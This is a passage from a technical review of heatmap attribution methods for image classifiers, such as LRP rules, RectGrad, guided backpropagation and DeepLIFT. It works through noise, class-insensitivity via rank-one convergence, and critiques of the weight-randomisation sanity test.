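| Z-plus | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row sums to 1, apart from rounding, so conservation doesn't distinguish these rules. As γ grows, the gamma rule approaches z-plus.

The gamma rule with γ = 1 and the alpha-2 beta-1 rule give almost identical results in the table only because the positive and negative contributions there nearly balance. With contributions of +10 and −0.1, the gamma rule gives 1.005 and −0.005, while alpha-2 beta-1 gives 2 and −1. The alpha-beta rule always assigns the same total negative relevance, however small the negative contributions are, so even slight counter-evidence can show up as a strong blue dot.

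Units with no negative contributions cause a different problem. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes common programs that add a small constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero. For these units, this makes the negative part of the formula zero, so alpha-2 beta-1 passes on twice the relevance the unit received.

Binder and colleagues calculate that when β is above zero, the positive relevance after t layers can total at most 2^(t−1) · (1 + β)^t times the starting amount. For alpha-2 beta-1 and ten layers, that is 524,288 times. This limit is loose, because the absolute shares from one unit add up to 3, so the total can at most triple at each layer. Tripling over ten layers would still multiply it by 59,049. Z-plus has no such growth. In line with this, Sixt and colleagues found that large values of α and β gave rather noisy maps.

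The gamma rule can also produce very large shares, because enlarging the positive contributions can bring a negative sum close to zero. For example, contributions of +10 and −12.4 add up to −2.4, but with γ = 0.25 the denominator is 12.5 − 12.4 = 0.1, and the shares are 125 and −124. This doesn't matter with a ReLU, where a unit with a negative sum is inactive and has no relevance to divide, but it does with other activation functions. Binder and colleagues exclude such cases from their proof by requiring γ to be above 1 and large enough for the positive contributions to dominate.

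Nyiri and Gibaru describe a common recipe that uses the gamma rule in the layers near the pixels, where people will see the noise, and either the gamma or the epsilon rule in higher layers. They object that users have to choose the constants and the mixture of rules for each dataset.

### How much noise RectGrad removes

Kim and colleagues compared RectGrad with the raw gradient, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT on a small network trained on CIFAR-10. For a fair comparison, they also thresholded the other methods' finished maps so that all maps were similarly sparse. RectGrad's maps had the lowest total variation on the test images. They also put the least attribution on the background in the 100 photographs whose objects the researchers had outlined.

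The random-patch test used a network trained with the same meaningless patch in every image. A version of RectGrad with smoother handling of max-pooling put the least attribution on the patch. This version divides the gradient among the positions in a pooling block in proportion to their activations, instead of giving it all to the position with the largest activation. Ordinary RectGrad and DeepLIFT did similarly well. All the other methods, including guided backpropagation, assigned the patch a non-trivial amount of attribution.

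Guided backpropagation drops negative gradients at every layer, as RectGrad does, but this was not enough to clear the patch. It was also unnecessary, since DeepLIFT keeps negative contributions and nearly matched RectGrad. RectGrad's advantage over guided backpropagation must come largely from its higher threshold, which also removes small positive values.

The effect of the threshold percentile on ImageNet photographs points the same way. Kim and colleagues varied it for pictures of a cabbage butterfly:

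| Percentile | Appearance of the map |
|---|---|
| 0 | Incomprehensible |
| 0 to 20 | Rapid improvement |
| 20 to 80 | Almost no change; resembles guided backpropagation times input |
| 80 to 90 | The butterfly, with some flowers or grass |
| Above 95 | Mainly the spots on the wings |

They suspect the plateau exists because most activations are zero. The threshold would then stay at about zero across that range, where RectGrad equals guided backpropagation. Their other ImageNet comparisons used the 98th percentile, which discards nearly everything.

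The formula suggests that removing negative values is only part of the reason for the improvement between percentiles 0 and 20. At percentile 0, the threshold is the smallest product in the layer, which is usually negative. An inactive ReLU has a product of zero, which is above that threshold, so RectGrad lets its gradient through. The incomprehensible map at percentile 0 therefore differs from the raw gradient map, because ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient at inactive ReLUs. Raising the percentile removes negative products and eventually blocks the inactive ReLUs too, and the pictures don't separate the two effects.

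Kim and colleagues tried a variant of RectGrad that ranks hidden units by the absolute value of activation times gradient, so strong negative products also pass. Its heatmaps often missed the distinctive parts of the object or highlighted the background, for example in pictures of a carton and a soup bowl. Both versions apply a percentile threshold at every layer and differ only in how they treat the sign, so this comparison is better evidence that negative values add clutter. However, it consists of sample images judged by eye.

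The test that kept only the top 5% of values showed that thresholding the finished map does not reproduce RectGrad's results, because it keeps the strong background dots. Clipping at zero has the same limitation. It turns a row of attributions 3, −2, 4, −3 into 3, 0, 4, 0, which lowers the total variation from 18 to 11 but leaves the remaining dots just as isolated. Kim and colleagues also plotted RectGrad without its final clipping, to show that this step was not what made it look better.

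### Removing small relevance instead of negative relevance

Pruned LRP filters at every layer without favouring one sign. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it to cut off the weakest part of the relevance in each layer before passing the rest on. The steps are:

1. Calculate the relevance of every unit in the layer with ordinary LRP.
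2. Separate the positive scores from the negative ones.
3. In each group, remove the smallest scores until they make up a chosen proportion p of the group's total.
4. Return the removed amount to the units that remain.

Suppose five units have relevances of 50, 30, 12, 5 and 3, and p is 10%. The method prunes the two smallest, which add up to 8, but keeps the 12 because removing it too would exceed the limit of 10. The simpler version then multiplies the remaining three by 100/92, which gives 54.3, 32.6 and 13.0. The other version sets the activations of the pruned units to zero and runs the LRP rule again, which can flip the sign of a unit's relevance.

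In tests on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, pruning made the maps much sparser, and even values of p below 20% had a large effect. The share of relevance inside the object's outline rose at first, then fell at high values of p as the method began to prune the object itself. The simpler version was always more stable than unpruned LRP under small changes to the image, though the researchers only had the resources to test this on ten images per dataset.

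Faithfulness mostly got slightly worse. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues measured how fast the class score fell as they altered pixels in order of relevance. The score fell about as steeply as before for the most relevant pixels and more slowly for the rest, as one would expect from a method that discards information about the ranking of weak pixels.

On synthetic DNA sequences with planted patterns, the pruned maps kept some scores inside the patterns that were smaller than noise elsewhere. A threshold on the finished map would have removed those scores before the noise. As with RectGrad, filtering inside the network can therefore produce maps that thresholding the finished map can't.

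But pruning does not remove the conflict between large contributions. If the scores 100, −90 and −9 made up a whole layer and p were 10%, the method would prune the −9 and enlarge the −90 to −99, so the strong red and blue dots would both remain. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues started from a mixture of LRP rules recommended for image networks, so their results don't show how well pruning would clean up heatmaps made with the basic rule alone.

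### When the positive pixel carries no signal

A positive-only rule can credit the wrong pixel in the distractor example. Pixel one holds the signal plus the lighting, pixel two holds only the lighting, and the classifier subtracts the second from the first. Let the signal s be 1 and the lighting d be −5. The pixels are then −4 and −5, the weights are 1 and −1, and the contributions are −4 and +5, which add up to the correct score of 1. Z-plus drops the −4 and gives all the relevance to pixel two, which contains no signal.

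The classifier performs the same subtraction on every image, but the rule's result depends on the lighting. When d is positive, only pixel one contributes positively, so it gets all the credit. When d is between −1 and 0, the two pixels share the credit. When d is below −1, pixel two gets all of it. If d is equally likely to fall anywhere between −5 and 5, the rule credits only the correct pixel in 50% of images, splits the credit in 10% and credits only the wrong pixel in 40%.

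The positive-only map correctly shows that pixel two raised the score in this image, but it hides the subtraction. A signed map would show two strong, opposing contributions, which at least suggests that the classifier is comparing the pixels.

The deep Taylor rule for pixels gives a less extreme result, but it still assigns most of the relevance to the pixel without the signal. If both pixels can range from −10 to 10, pixel one gets a credit of 6 and pixel two a credit of 15, or shares of 0.29 and 0.71.

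Clipping the raw gradient at display would keep pixel one, whose gradient is 1, but only because the signal happens to brighten that pixel. If the signal darkened it, the classifier would need the weights −1 and 1, and clipping would leave only pixel two.

Inside a ReLU network, contributions can't change sign from image to image, because the activations are never negative and the weights are fixed. So the z-plus rule always credits the inputs that have positive weights, whether they carry the signal or cancel a distractor. In transformers, the signs can change from image to image at every layer.

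### Transformers and negative activations

Transformers have negative activations for two main reasons. Many use GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that outputs slightly negative values for negative inputs. They also use layer normalisation, which subtracts the average from a group of values and divides by their standard deviation, so some results are usually negative.

Normalisation also stops relevance from adding up to the output. Scaling the inputs by a positive factor k leaves the output almost unchanged, so f(kx) ≈ f(x), whereas a ReLU network without biases gives k·f(x). Differentiating with respect to k shows that gradient times input then sums to nearly zero, because positive and negative relevance nearly cancel. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) avoids this by treating the divisor as a constant, which makes normalisation linear. It also treats the attention weights as constants.

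Later rules mostly build on these two steps. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also sends relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, since a patch can matter by directing attention elsewhere. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) adds the relevance of the positional encodings, the numbers that record where each patch lies in the image. It reports that maps without this part picked out a few patches, while maps made from the positional part alone covered the whole object. A map may therefore be sparse because the method left out some of the relevance.

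Achtibat and colleagues pass relevance unchanged through activation functions such as GELU, from output to input, because these functions have only one input. They found that the epsilon rule gave noisy maps for vision transformers but no visible noise for language models, and they suspect the difference may arise because text is discrete. To reduce the noise, they apply the gamma rule only to vision transformers, in the linear and convolutional layers outside the attention module, and advise tuning γ for each model and dataset.

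Their generalised gamma rule enlarges only the contributions that have the same sign as the unit's sum. For the earlier unit with contributions of +10 and −12.4, the ordinary gamma rule with γ = 0.25 divides by 0.1 and returns shares of 125 and −124. The generalised rule enlarges −12.4 to −15.5, divides by −5.5 and returns much smaller shares of −1.82 and 2.82.

The rule now favours contributions with the same sign as the unit's sum. An input that pushed the unit below zero helped cause its negative output, and the unit's own relevance indicates whether that output helped the class. Achtibat and colleagues write that the rule becomes z-plus as γ goes to infinity, but by their formula this is true only for units with a positive sum. For units with a negative sum, the limit distributes relevance among the negative contributions alone.

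*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) also used a generalised gamma rule, with γ = 0.2, for networks whose inputs were often negative because they had been standardised.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extend LRP to vision transformers that merge patches or restrict attention to windows. They write z-plus with positive weights, aⱼ·wⱼₖ⁺, where the usual definition has positive contributions. The two formulas agree after a ReLU but not when activations can be negative. Suppose a unit has these three inputs:

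| Activation | Weight | Contribution | Share by positive contributions | Share by positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 20 |
| −1.9 | 1 | −1.9 | 0 | −19 |
| −3 | −1 | 3 | 0.6 | 0 |

The version with positive weights gives nothing to the input that contributed most. It also brings back the near-cancellation that z-plus is supposed to prevent, because 2 and −1.9 add up to only 0.1.

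In practice, Nishankar and colleagues use a milder gamma rule with γ = 0.25, and only 0.05 in the deep convolutional layers of one family of networks. This rule also enlarges positive weights. In the example, it changes the second input's share from −0.61 under the basic rule to −0.76, whereas enlarging positive contributions would have changed it to −0.44. The gamma rule can therefore strengthen opposing scores in some units, although Nishankar and colleagues report that it makes the map less noisy overall.

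They say that γ trades visual quality against the balance of signs and does not affect validity, because every γ conserves relevance. But all the rules in the three-contribution table also conserve relevance, and a reader would draw different conclusions from each rule's scores.

Other methods for transformers discard negative contributions. One method by Chefer and colleagues multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, keeps the positive products and averages them over the attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation in a layer). Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that this method is more faithful than an earlier version, but object that it ignores evidence against the class.

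## Whether positive-only heatmaps depend on the class and the trained weights

A positive-only heatmap often looks like a line drawing of the object. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, can make a similar drawing without any classifier. To check whether a heatmap shows more than edges, one can request the map for a different class or replace the trained weights with random values. A map that explains a class score should change in both cases.

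### The randomisation test

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the randomisation test, which compares the heatmaps of one image before and after randomising a network's weights. The cascading version starts with the layer that produces the logits and works down towards the pixels, randomising one more layer at each step. The independent version randomises a single layer and keeps the trained weights everywhere else.

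They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels well enough to pass 95% accuracy on the training images, but such networks can only guess on new images. If a method produces much the same maps for them as for a properly trained network, its maps don't show what links the images to their classes.

The tests randomised the weights of Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, in 17 steps, and also used small networks trained on images of handwritten digits and clothes. The raw-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients at every ReLU, gave maps that barely changed when the last layers were randomised. When a network had been trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

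*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* wrongly stated that guided backpropagation maps did not change however many layers were randomised. Sixt and colleagues obtained different maps and confirmed that a bug in the study's code had kept the maps identical for the early layers. An erratum on Adebayo's code page for the paper now says that guided backpropagation ignores the weights of the higher layers but that randomising the lower layers distorts the map. Even with every weight random, the map still looks much like the input image.

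The corrected finding is still a serious problem because the higher layers combine edges and textures into scores for particular classes. A map that doesn't depend on their weights can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

### Why z-plus gives every class nearly the same map

Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in the z-plus rule, which shares out relevance in proportion to positive contributions, and they have a mathematical explanation for it. Suppose the vector v holds the starting relevance, with the logit of the chosen class in one position and zeros elsewhere. For each layer, let Z be the matrix whose columns list the shares that each unit gives to its inputs. The relevance at the pixels is then

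R = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ · v.

Changing the class changes only v. The matrices depend on the image and the weights, and under z-plus they have no negative entries.

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of a single vector c. Such a matrix equals c·γᵀ for some vector γ, so multiplying it by v gives c times the number γ·v. Choosing a different class changes only this number. It can therefore change the brightness of the whole map, or flip its sign if the logit is negative, but it can't change the pattern. Plotting programs usually rescale the brightness, which removes that difference as well.

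The proof follows the angles between the columns. Each column of Z₁·Z₂ is a sum of the columns of Z₁ with non-negative weights, so it has to lie between them. The largest angle between columns can therefore never grow as the product gets longer. It shrinks to zero under these conditions:

- the sizes of the matrices stay bounded, and the matrices approach a limit;
- no column of the limit consists entirely of zeros;
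- no two columns of the limit are at right angles.

This example uses a network with two units in every layer and the same share matrix at every layer, with rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). Each column sums to 1, so the rule conserves relevance. The table starts with all the relevance on one class or the other.

| Layers passed | Starting from class A | Starting from class B | Difference at the first unit |
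|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.3 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 5 | (0.57247, 0.42753) | (0.57004, 0.42996) | 0.0024 |

Every layer multiplies the difference between the classes by 0.3, and after five layers almost none is left.

The signed matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 2) also has columns that add up to 1, but it multiplies the difference between the two entries by 3 at every layer. After five layers, class A gives (122, −121) and class B gives (−121, 122). The classes are easy to tell apart, but the maps contain the large opposing scores that make relevance maps look noisy. Negative shares produce both effects, so a rule that drops them removes noise and class information together.

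The two maps in the signed example are almost exact opposites. A signed heatmap would show them with red and blue swapped, but a heatmap of absolute values would make them look the same. So negative shares can preserve a difference between classes that some plots hide.

Dropping negatives makes the classes converge only if the units also share inputs, so that their relevance mixes on the way down. Removing the −1s from the signed matrix and rescaling the columns gives the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which pass the difference between the classes on unchanged. The theorem excludes this matrix because its columns are at right angles.

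This mixing is thorough in a dense layer, where every unit connects to every input. A 1 × 1 convolution doesn't mix positions, so the relevance converges separately at each one. Larger filters overlap and mix neighbouring positions, but Sixt and colleagues expect convergence across the whole image to be slower than in dense layers.

The theorem describes an infinite sequence of matrices, but VGG-16 has only 16 layers with weights. To estimate how quickly convergence happens, Sixt and colleagues multiplied random non-negative matrices with dimensions like those of VGG-16. The columns converged exponentially fast and were the same up to rounding error after seven multiplications. The simulation left out the spatial size of the filters, so it shows that convergence can be fast enough to matter but doesn't measure how fast it is in a real network.

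Under this argument, the map still depends on the network, because the common pattern c depends on the image and on the weights of the lower layers. The later layers lose their influence on the map, including the last one, which decides between the classes.

### Measurements on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer CIFAR-10 network, using 200 validation images. They first compared each method's map for the correct class with its map for a random class. For most of the rules that modify backpropagation, including z-plus, guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad, the two maps had a structural similarity very close to 1, where 1 means identical. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8.

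Z-plus maps can depend very little on the class. In one example, z-plus maps of the same image were made on VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", and both were scaled to run from 0 to 1. The L1 norm of their difference, which is the sum of its absolute values, was 0.000371.

The randomisation test split the methods into the same two groups. The first group's maps stayed nearly the same even after some convolutional layers were randomised. Randomising the last layer sometimes flipped the sign of a whole z-plus map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original with an inverted copy and kept the higher similarity. Without this step, a flipped map would have counted as a large change even though its pattern was the same.

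A third measurement, cosine similarity convergence, tests the explanation more directly. They replaced the relevance at a chosen layer with two different random vectors, sent both back towards the pixels, and measured the cosine of the angle between the two results at each layer. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. With five random vectors for each image, they followed 1,000 paths in all.

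The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for every modified rule except DeepLIFT. For z-plus on the CIFAR-10 network, the median exceeded 0.999999, so even six layers were enough for convergence. The basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input in these networks, did not converge. In convolutional layers, the similarity was calculated separately at each position, so a high value doesn't by itself show that the relevance has the same distribution across the image.

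The alpha-2 beta-1 rule, which keeps some negative relevance, still converged. Alpha-5 beta-4, which gives it more weight, converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier. Among these rules, much information about the class survived only when the weight on negative contributions was large enough to make the maps noisy again.

The matrix theorem covers only some of the methods. In guided backpropagation, deconvolution and RectGrad, what gets dropped depends on the backward signal itself, so one can't write these methods as multiplication by a fixed chain of non-negative matrices. Sixt and colleagues measured convergence for them but explained it with a different theory.

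They also suggest two reasons why more users had not noticed the problem. Common test images contain a single class of object, so a map of the object looks right whichever class the user selects. And if the map looks wrong, users can easily blame the network, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. The limitation may matter less for some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where they expect that local, low-level features are enough to predict the disease and that there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

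### DeepLIFT and the effect of separating the signs

DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value on a reference image, tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other. Negative relevance from the layer above becomes positive in the layer below when it passes through a negative weight. DeepLIFT can therefore credit a pixel that raises the logit by weakening a unit that was lowering it. Z-plus and guided backpropagation both leave out this kind of contribution.

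To test whether this exchange prevents convergence, Sixt and colleagues removed it. In their altered version, positive weights carried only positive relevance and negative weights carried only negative relevance. This leaves two separate chains of matrices, one non-negative and one non-positive. Each pair of matrices in the non-positive chain multiplies to a non-negative matrix, so both chains should converge.

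The altered version converged about as fast as z-plus. On ResNet-50, numerical problems gave a cosine of 0 in the first layers, so the evidence there is less complete. Still, this is the best test of the explanation, because it removes one feature of a working method and produces the predicted failure. It also shows that keeping negative relevance is not enough if the positive and negative parts never interact.

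DeepLIFT also nearly matched RectGrad in the random-patch test by Kim and colleagues. A method can therefore keep uninformative pixels fairly dark while its heatmap still depends on the class, although the two results come from different networks.

### Using different rules in different layers

A common approach applies the basic rule in the dense layers near the output and an alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. The basic rule keeps negative relevance where the network separates the classes, and the alpha-beta rule reduces noise closer to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues tested this approach with alpha-1 beta-0 (the z-plus rule) and with alpha-2 beta-1.

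On VGG-16 it partly worked. Randomizing the weights changed the maps, and the relevance did not converge in the three dense layers, but it began to converge as soon as it reached the convolutional layers. As a result, the class could affect which areas of the image were brighter, but not which details stood out within an area. Such a map might correctly move from a dog to a cat in the same photograph, yet outline the cat the same way for "tiger cat" and "Persian cat".

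The recipe helped less with ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer. Below that layer, global average pooling takes the mean of each feature map, so every position receives the same backward signal. The last convolutional feature maps are only 7 × 7, and a few 3 × 3 filters can mix relevance across most of that grid. Sixt and colleagues found that the recipe did not prevent convergence across the whole image. They reached a similar conclusion about contrastive variants, because subtracting the evidence for other classes does not change the underlying convergence.

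### Recovering the image from random weights

Rank-one convergence explains why all classes share a pattern but not why the pattern looks like the image. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) offer an explanation for guided backpropagation in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. They prove that this method approximately reconstructs the input in a simple random network, regardless of the class chosen.

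The network has one convolutional layer with ReLUs, followed by a dense layer that produces the logits. It has many filters, and all its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. Under these assumptions, the guided backpropagation map is approximately the image itself, while the raw gradient is approximately random noise.

The result comes from averaging many filters over one patch of the image:

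1. A filter is active only if its weights have a positive product with the patch, so every active filter points at least partly in the patch's direction.
2. In every other direction, the random weights are positive as often as negative, and they cancel in the average. The average of the active filters therefore points in the direction of the patch.
3. Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by a gradient that is positive or zero, so the sum still points towards the patch. Putting all the patches together gives a picture of the image.
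4. The raw gradient multiplies the filters by positive and negative numbers that average zero. The patch's direction cancels along with everything else, leaving noise.

The average in step 2 has the same length for every patch, however faint or bright, so the reconstruction keeps each patch's pattern better than its contrast with the rest of the image.

Small filters matter because averaging works well only if there are many filters for each pixel in a patch. Nie and colleagues calculate that for 3 × 3 filters on a colour image, about 1,000 are enough to keep the error below 0.1. Without local filters, the number needed becomes unrealistically large. On a 64 × 64 image, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

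Deconvolution lets gradients through inactive ReLUs, so it produces noise in the simple network. With max-pooling added, it behaves much like guided backpropagation. The largest value in a block usually belongs to an active unit, so max-pooling blocks the gradients to most inactive units. Nie and colleagues suggest that the remaining difference between the two methods may cause the texture-like patterns in deconvolution maps.

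Trained weights are not random, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Nie and colleagues argue that a trained network recovers only part of the image. Many filters in its first layer respond to edges, so plain patches activate few of them and disappear from the map. Later convolutional layers filter out more of the image.

To explain why the class still makes no difference, they point out that two units in VGG-16's first dense layer had very similar distributions of weights. They infer that all the units in this layer send back nearly the same map. This inference is weaker than the theorem, because two units can have the same distribution of weights but have their largest weights on different inputs.

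Their experiments support the conclusion better. They loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up and left the later layers random. The guided backpropagation map lost more of the background as they added trained convolutional layers, but adding the trained dense layers hardly changed it. They also randomised one layer at a time in a fully trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the map, while randomising a late convolutional layer left it clean and free of background. The map therefore depends on training, mainly through the convolutional layers.

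They also compared maps for pairs of random classes on 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The raw-gradient maps differed much more between classes than those from guided backpropagation or deconvolution, in both the trained and the random VGG-16. In another example, they altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a kind of fur hat. The raw-gradient map changed considerably, while the other two hardly changed. That example is harder to interpret, because raw gradients can change sharply between almost identical images even when the predicted class stays the same.

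### Alignment with the input

Zheng and colleagues extend the recovery result to z-plus, RectGrad and the other rules they class as negative filtering. For networks with one hidden layer, they prove two theorems about how closely these rules align the heatmap with the image, again measured by the cosine.

The first theorem assumes that the weight vectors are independent, have mean zero and are isotropic, meaning equally likely to point in any direction. With enough hidden units, any of these rules then gives a map approximately equal to the image when both are scaled to the same length. Independent normal weights are isotropic, so Nie and colleagues' theorem is a special case.

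The second theorem is about how alignment builds up over several layers. It assumes that the hidden units' weight vectors are orthogonal and have the same length. It compares a backward signal proportional to the hidden layer's activations with one whose values are drawn independently from a single distribution. The first signal gives a map at least as well aligned with the image as the second, and the two maps are equally well aligned only if all the activations are equal.

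For example, suppose two hidden units have weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the image is (3, 1), so the activations are also 3 and 1. A backward signal of (3, 1) reproduces the image, giving a cosine similarity of 1 with it. An even signal of (1, 1) gives the map (1, 1), whose cosine similarity with the image is 0.89. So if filtering in a higher layer makes the signal more like the activations, the next layer down can make it more like that layer's input, and so on down to the pixels.

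Zheng and colleagues tested this build-up on VGG-16 by using a positive-only rule in the top layers and ordinary backpropagation below, then extending the positive-only rule down one layer at a time. As they did so, alignment with the image rose for guided backpropagation, RectGrad and z-plus. Replacing the backward signal with the layer's activations gave better alignment than any of the three.

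Alignment was stronger with random weights than with trained ones, which is consistent with the theorems. In the trained network, the weight vectors were further from being at right angles to each other, and their lengths varied more. The trained network's maps also lost background such as leaves and branches but kept the outline of a bird.

The distribution of the random weights also mattered. Weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which is isotropic but not normal, gave about the same alignment as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 gave much worse alignment and distorted the colours. These results support isotropy as the relevant condition, rather than the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues assumed.

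The proof's extension to z-plus covers only a simplified version of the rule. Zheng and colleagues leave out the division by each unit's total, arguing that programs rescale the finished map anyway. But rescaling can only cancel a factor common to the whole map, and z-plus divides by a different total at every unit. Their measurements on z-plus still agree with the theory.

### Where the two explanations disagree

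Rank-one convergence and alignment can both be true, since convergence explains why the starting class stops mattering and alignment explains why the remaining pattern resembles the image. But Zheng and colleagues argue that their account makes better predictions, and they tested this by removing weights from the upper layers instead of randomising them.

Zheng and colleagues kept the connections from only 0.25% of the inputs in dense layers, and only the first row and column of each filter in convolutional layers. The maps lost much of their content, whereas putting random weights in the same layers changed them much less. Zheng and colleagues say that, under the rank-one account, no alteration of the top layers should change the maps. They explain the difference by arguing that random weights still allow the signal to align with the activations, but removing most of the weights prevents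 this.

The experiment counts against a simple version of the rank-one account, in which the top layers never matter. It doesn't contradict the theorem, because removing most of a layer's weights can produce columns of zeros and columns at right angles, both of which the theorem excludes. Sixt and colleagues also said that relevance mixes slowly between distant positions in convolutional layers, so if relevance enters at only a few positions, parts of the map may stay dark.

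The accounts also differ on what the maps are good for. Sixt and colleagues conclude that most of these methods do not explain the network's decision faithfully. Zheng and colleagues say the maps show what information the network uses from the input, rather than how important each pixel is. The layer experiments support a narrower version of this second view, that the map shows what gets through the convolutional layers. If the map is nearly the same for the cat and dog classes, it can't show which class that information supports.

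### Objections to the randomisation test

Several researchers have argued that a heatmap can fail the randomisation test even though it depends on the weights. One reason is the treatment of signs. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still looked like the originals. The rank correlation with the original maps stayed high for absolute values but dropped to zero almost immediately for signed values.

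The similarity came from the image, which both methods multiply by a gradient. Even multiplying an image by random numbers leaves its outline visible, especially for a digit on a background of zeros. Sundararajan and Taly therefore replied that integrated gradients passes the test if one keeps the signs, though this doesn't help a map that has only positive values. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) likewise found that the signed rank correlation for integrated gradients fell close to zero once the last layer was random. It also found that DeepLIFT and all the methods that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomisation, which agrees with Sixt and colleagues.

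A second objection, from Yona and Greenfeld (2021), is that the tasks in the original study confounded its results, so a method's maps could stay similar even if the method was sensitive to the model. For example, two very different networks may both respond to a white digit on a black background because the image contains nothing else.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber et al., 2022) adds that the test gives better scores to noisy heatmaps. The structural similarity index depends on how the values in two maps vary together. Two maps of independent random dots do not vary together, so their similarity is near zero, which counts as the best possible result. A method could therefore improve its score by adding noise unrelated to the network.

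They also argue that randomising from the top down preserves much of the network's behaviour. In a ResNet, the skip connections carry signals past the randomised layer. When they randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were clearly correlated, and the LRP map hardly changed. The relevance that went through the random weights did change, but most of the relevance went through the skip connection.

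If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no set of weights above them can make the logit depend on it. A faithful map should therefore leave that pixel dark both before and after those weights are randomised. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose a unit with random weights has two groups of inputs, equal in number, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. If the stronger group's total contribution is positive, then by their theorem the chance that the weaker group contributes more is about 3% or less.

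Zheng and colleagues doubt that strong activations are the main reason for the similar maps. They sent signals back through VGG-16 from either the strongest 10% of activations in a layer or the weakest 10% of the nonzero ones. The two sets of maps differed when the signals started from a low layer, but were almost the same when they started from high layers. Strong activations can still explain why some features survive randomisation.

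Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomising the weights changes a map, but that a larger change doesn't mean the method is better. They also found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants beat the raw gradient in tests that blur the highest-scoring regions, which measure something other than sensitivity to the weights.

These objections weaken the randomisation test more than the case against positive-only rules. When Sixt and colleagues compared two classes, they kept the weights fixed, so surviving skip connections and activations can't explain why the maps matched. Noise may have made the gradient-based maps less similar, but it can't have raised the similarity of the positive-only maps to nearly 1. Two classes may share some evidence, but it is hard to see why a random class would have almost the same evidence as the correct one on image after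 image. DeepLIFT's behaviour also changes when its signs no longer interact, which suggests that the backward rule is the cause.

### Revised versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, propose two revisions of the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). The first, Smooth MPRT, reduces noise before comparing the maps by averaging each method's attributions over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, for both the original and the randomised network. It also randomises the layers from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't keep passing on the same features.

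With this averaging, the gradient-based maps from before and after randomisation became much more similar, so these methods did worse than in the original test. The results for z-plus and guided backpropagation hardly changed. Noise had therefore made the gradient-based methods look better than they were, but it explained only a small part of the difference between methods. The largest gap in structural similarity fell by roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

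The second revision, Efficient MPRT, doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how complex each map is and calculates

(complexity after randomisation − complexity before) / complexity before.

Hedström and colleagues measure a map's complexity by sorting its attribution values into bins and calculating the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly. They expect a faithful map to become more complex when the network is random. They tested ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset, and no method was consistently best. None produced maps as complex as a completely random map.

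This measure avoids rewarding noise in the comparison, but it ignores where the attribution lies. If the attribution moved from the cat to the dog and kept the same set of values, the entropy would not change. The entropy could also rise even when neither map depends on the class, because guided backpropagation shows mostly edges with a trained VGG-16 but reconstructs fine details of the whole image with one that has random weights.

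Researchers still use the original form of the test, including the unsigned comparison that critics objected to. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a new image transformer, HiT, from the deepest layers to the shallowest and reports absolute rank and Pearson correlations. It takes the low similarity as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. Low similarity shows that the map responds to the weights, but a noisy map could produce equally low similarity without highlighting the right regions.

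## Ways to keep negative evidence

Negative evidence is image content that lowers the score of the class being explained. Irrelevant content leaves the score unchanged, and content that supports another class may or may not lower it. Positive-only rules can't show negative evidence. Several methods restore negative scores while trying to avoid scattered heatmaps, but in some of them a negative score only means that a pixel is unimportant.

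### A cat, a dog and a leash

Suppose a photograph contains a cat, a dog, a leash and a blank wall. The classifier has two classes, and each class's logit is the sum of the four regions' contributions.

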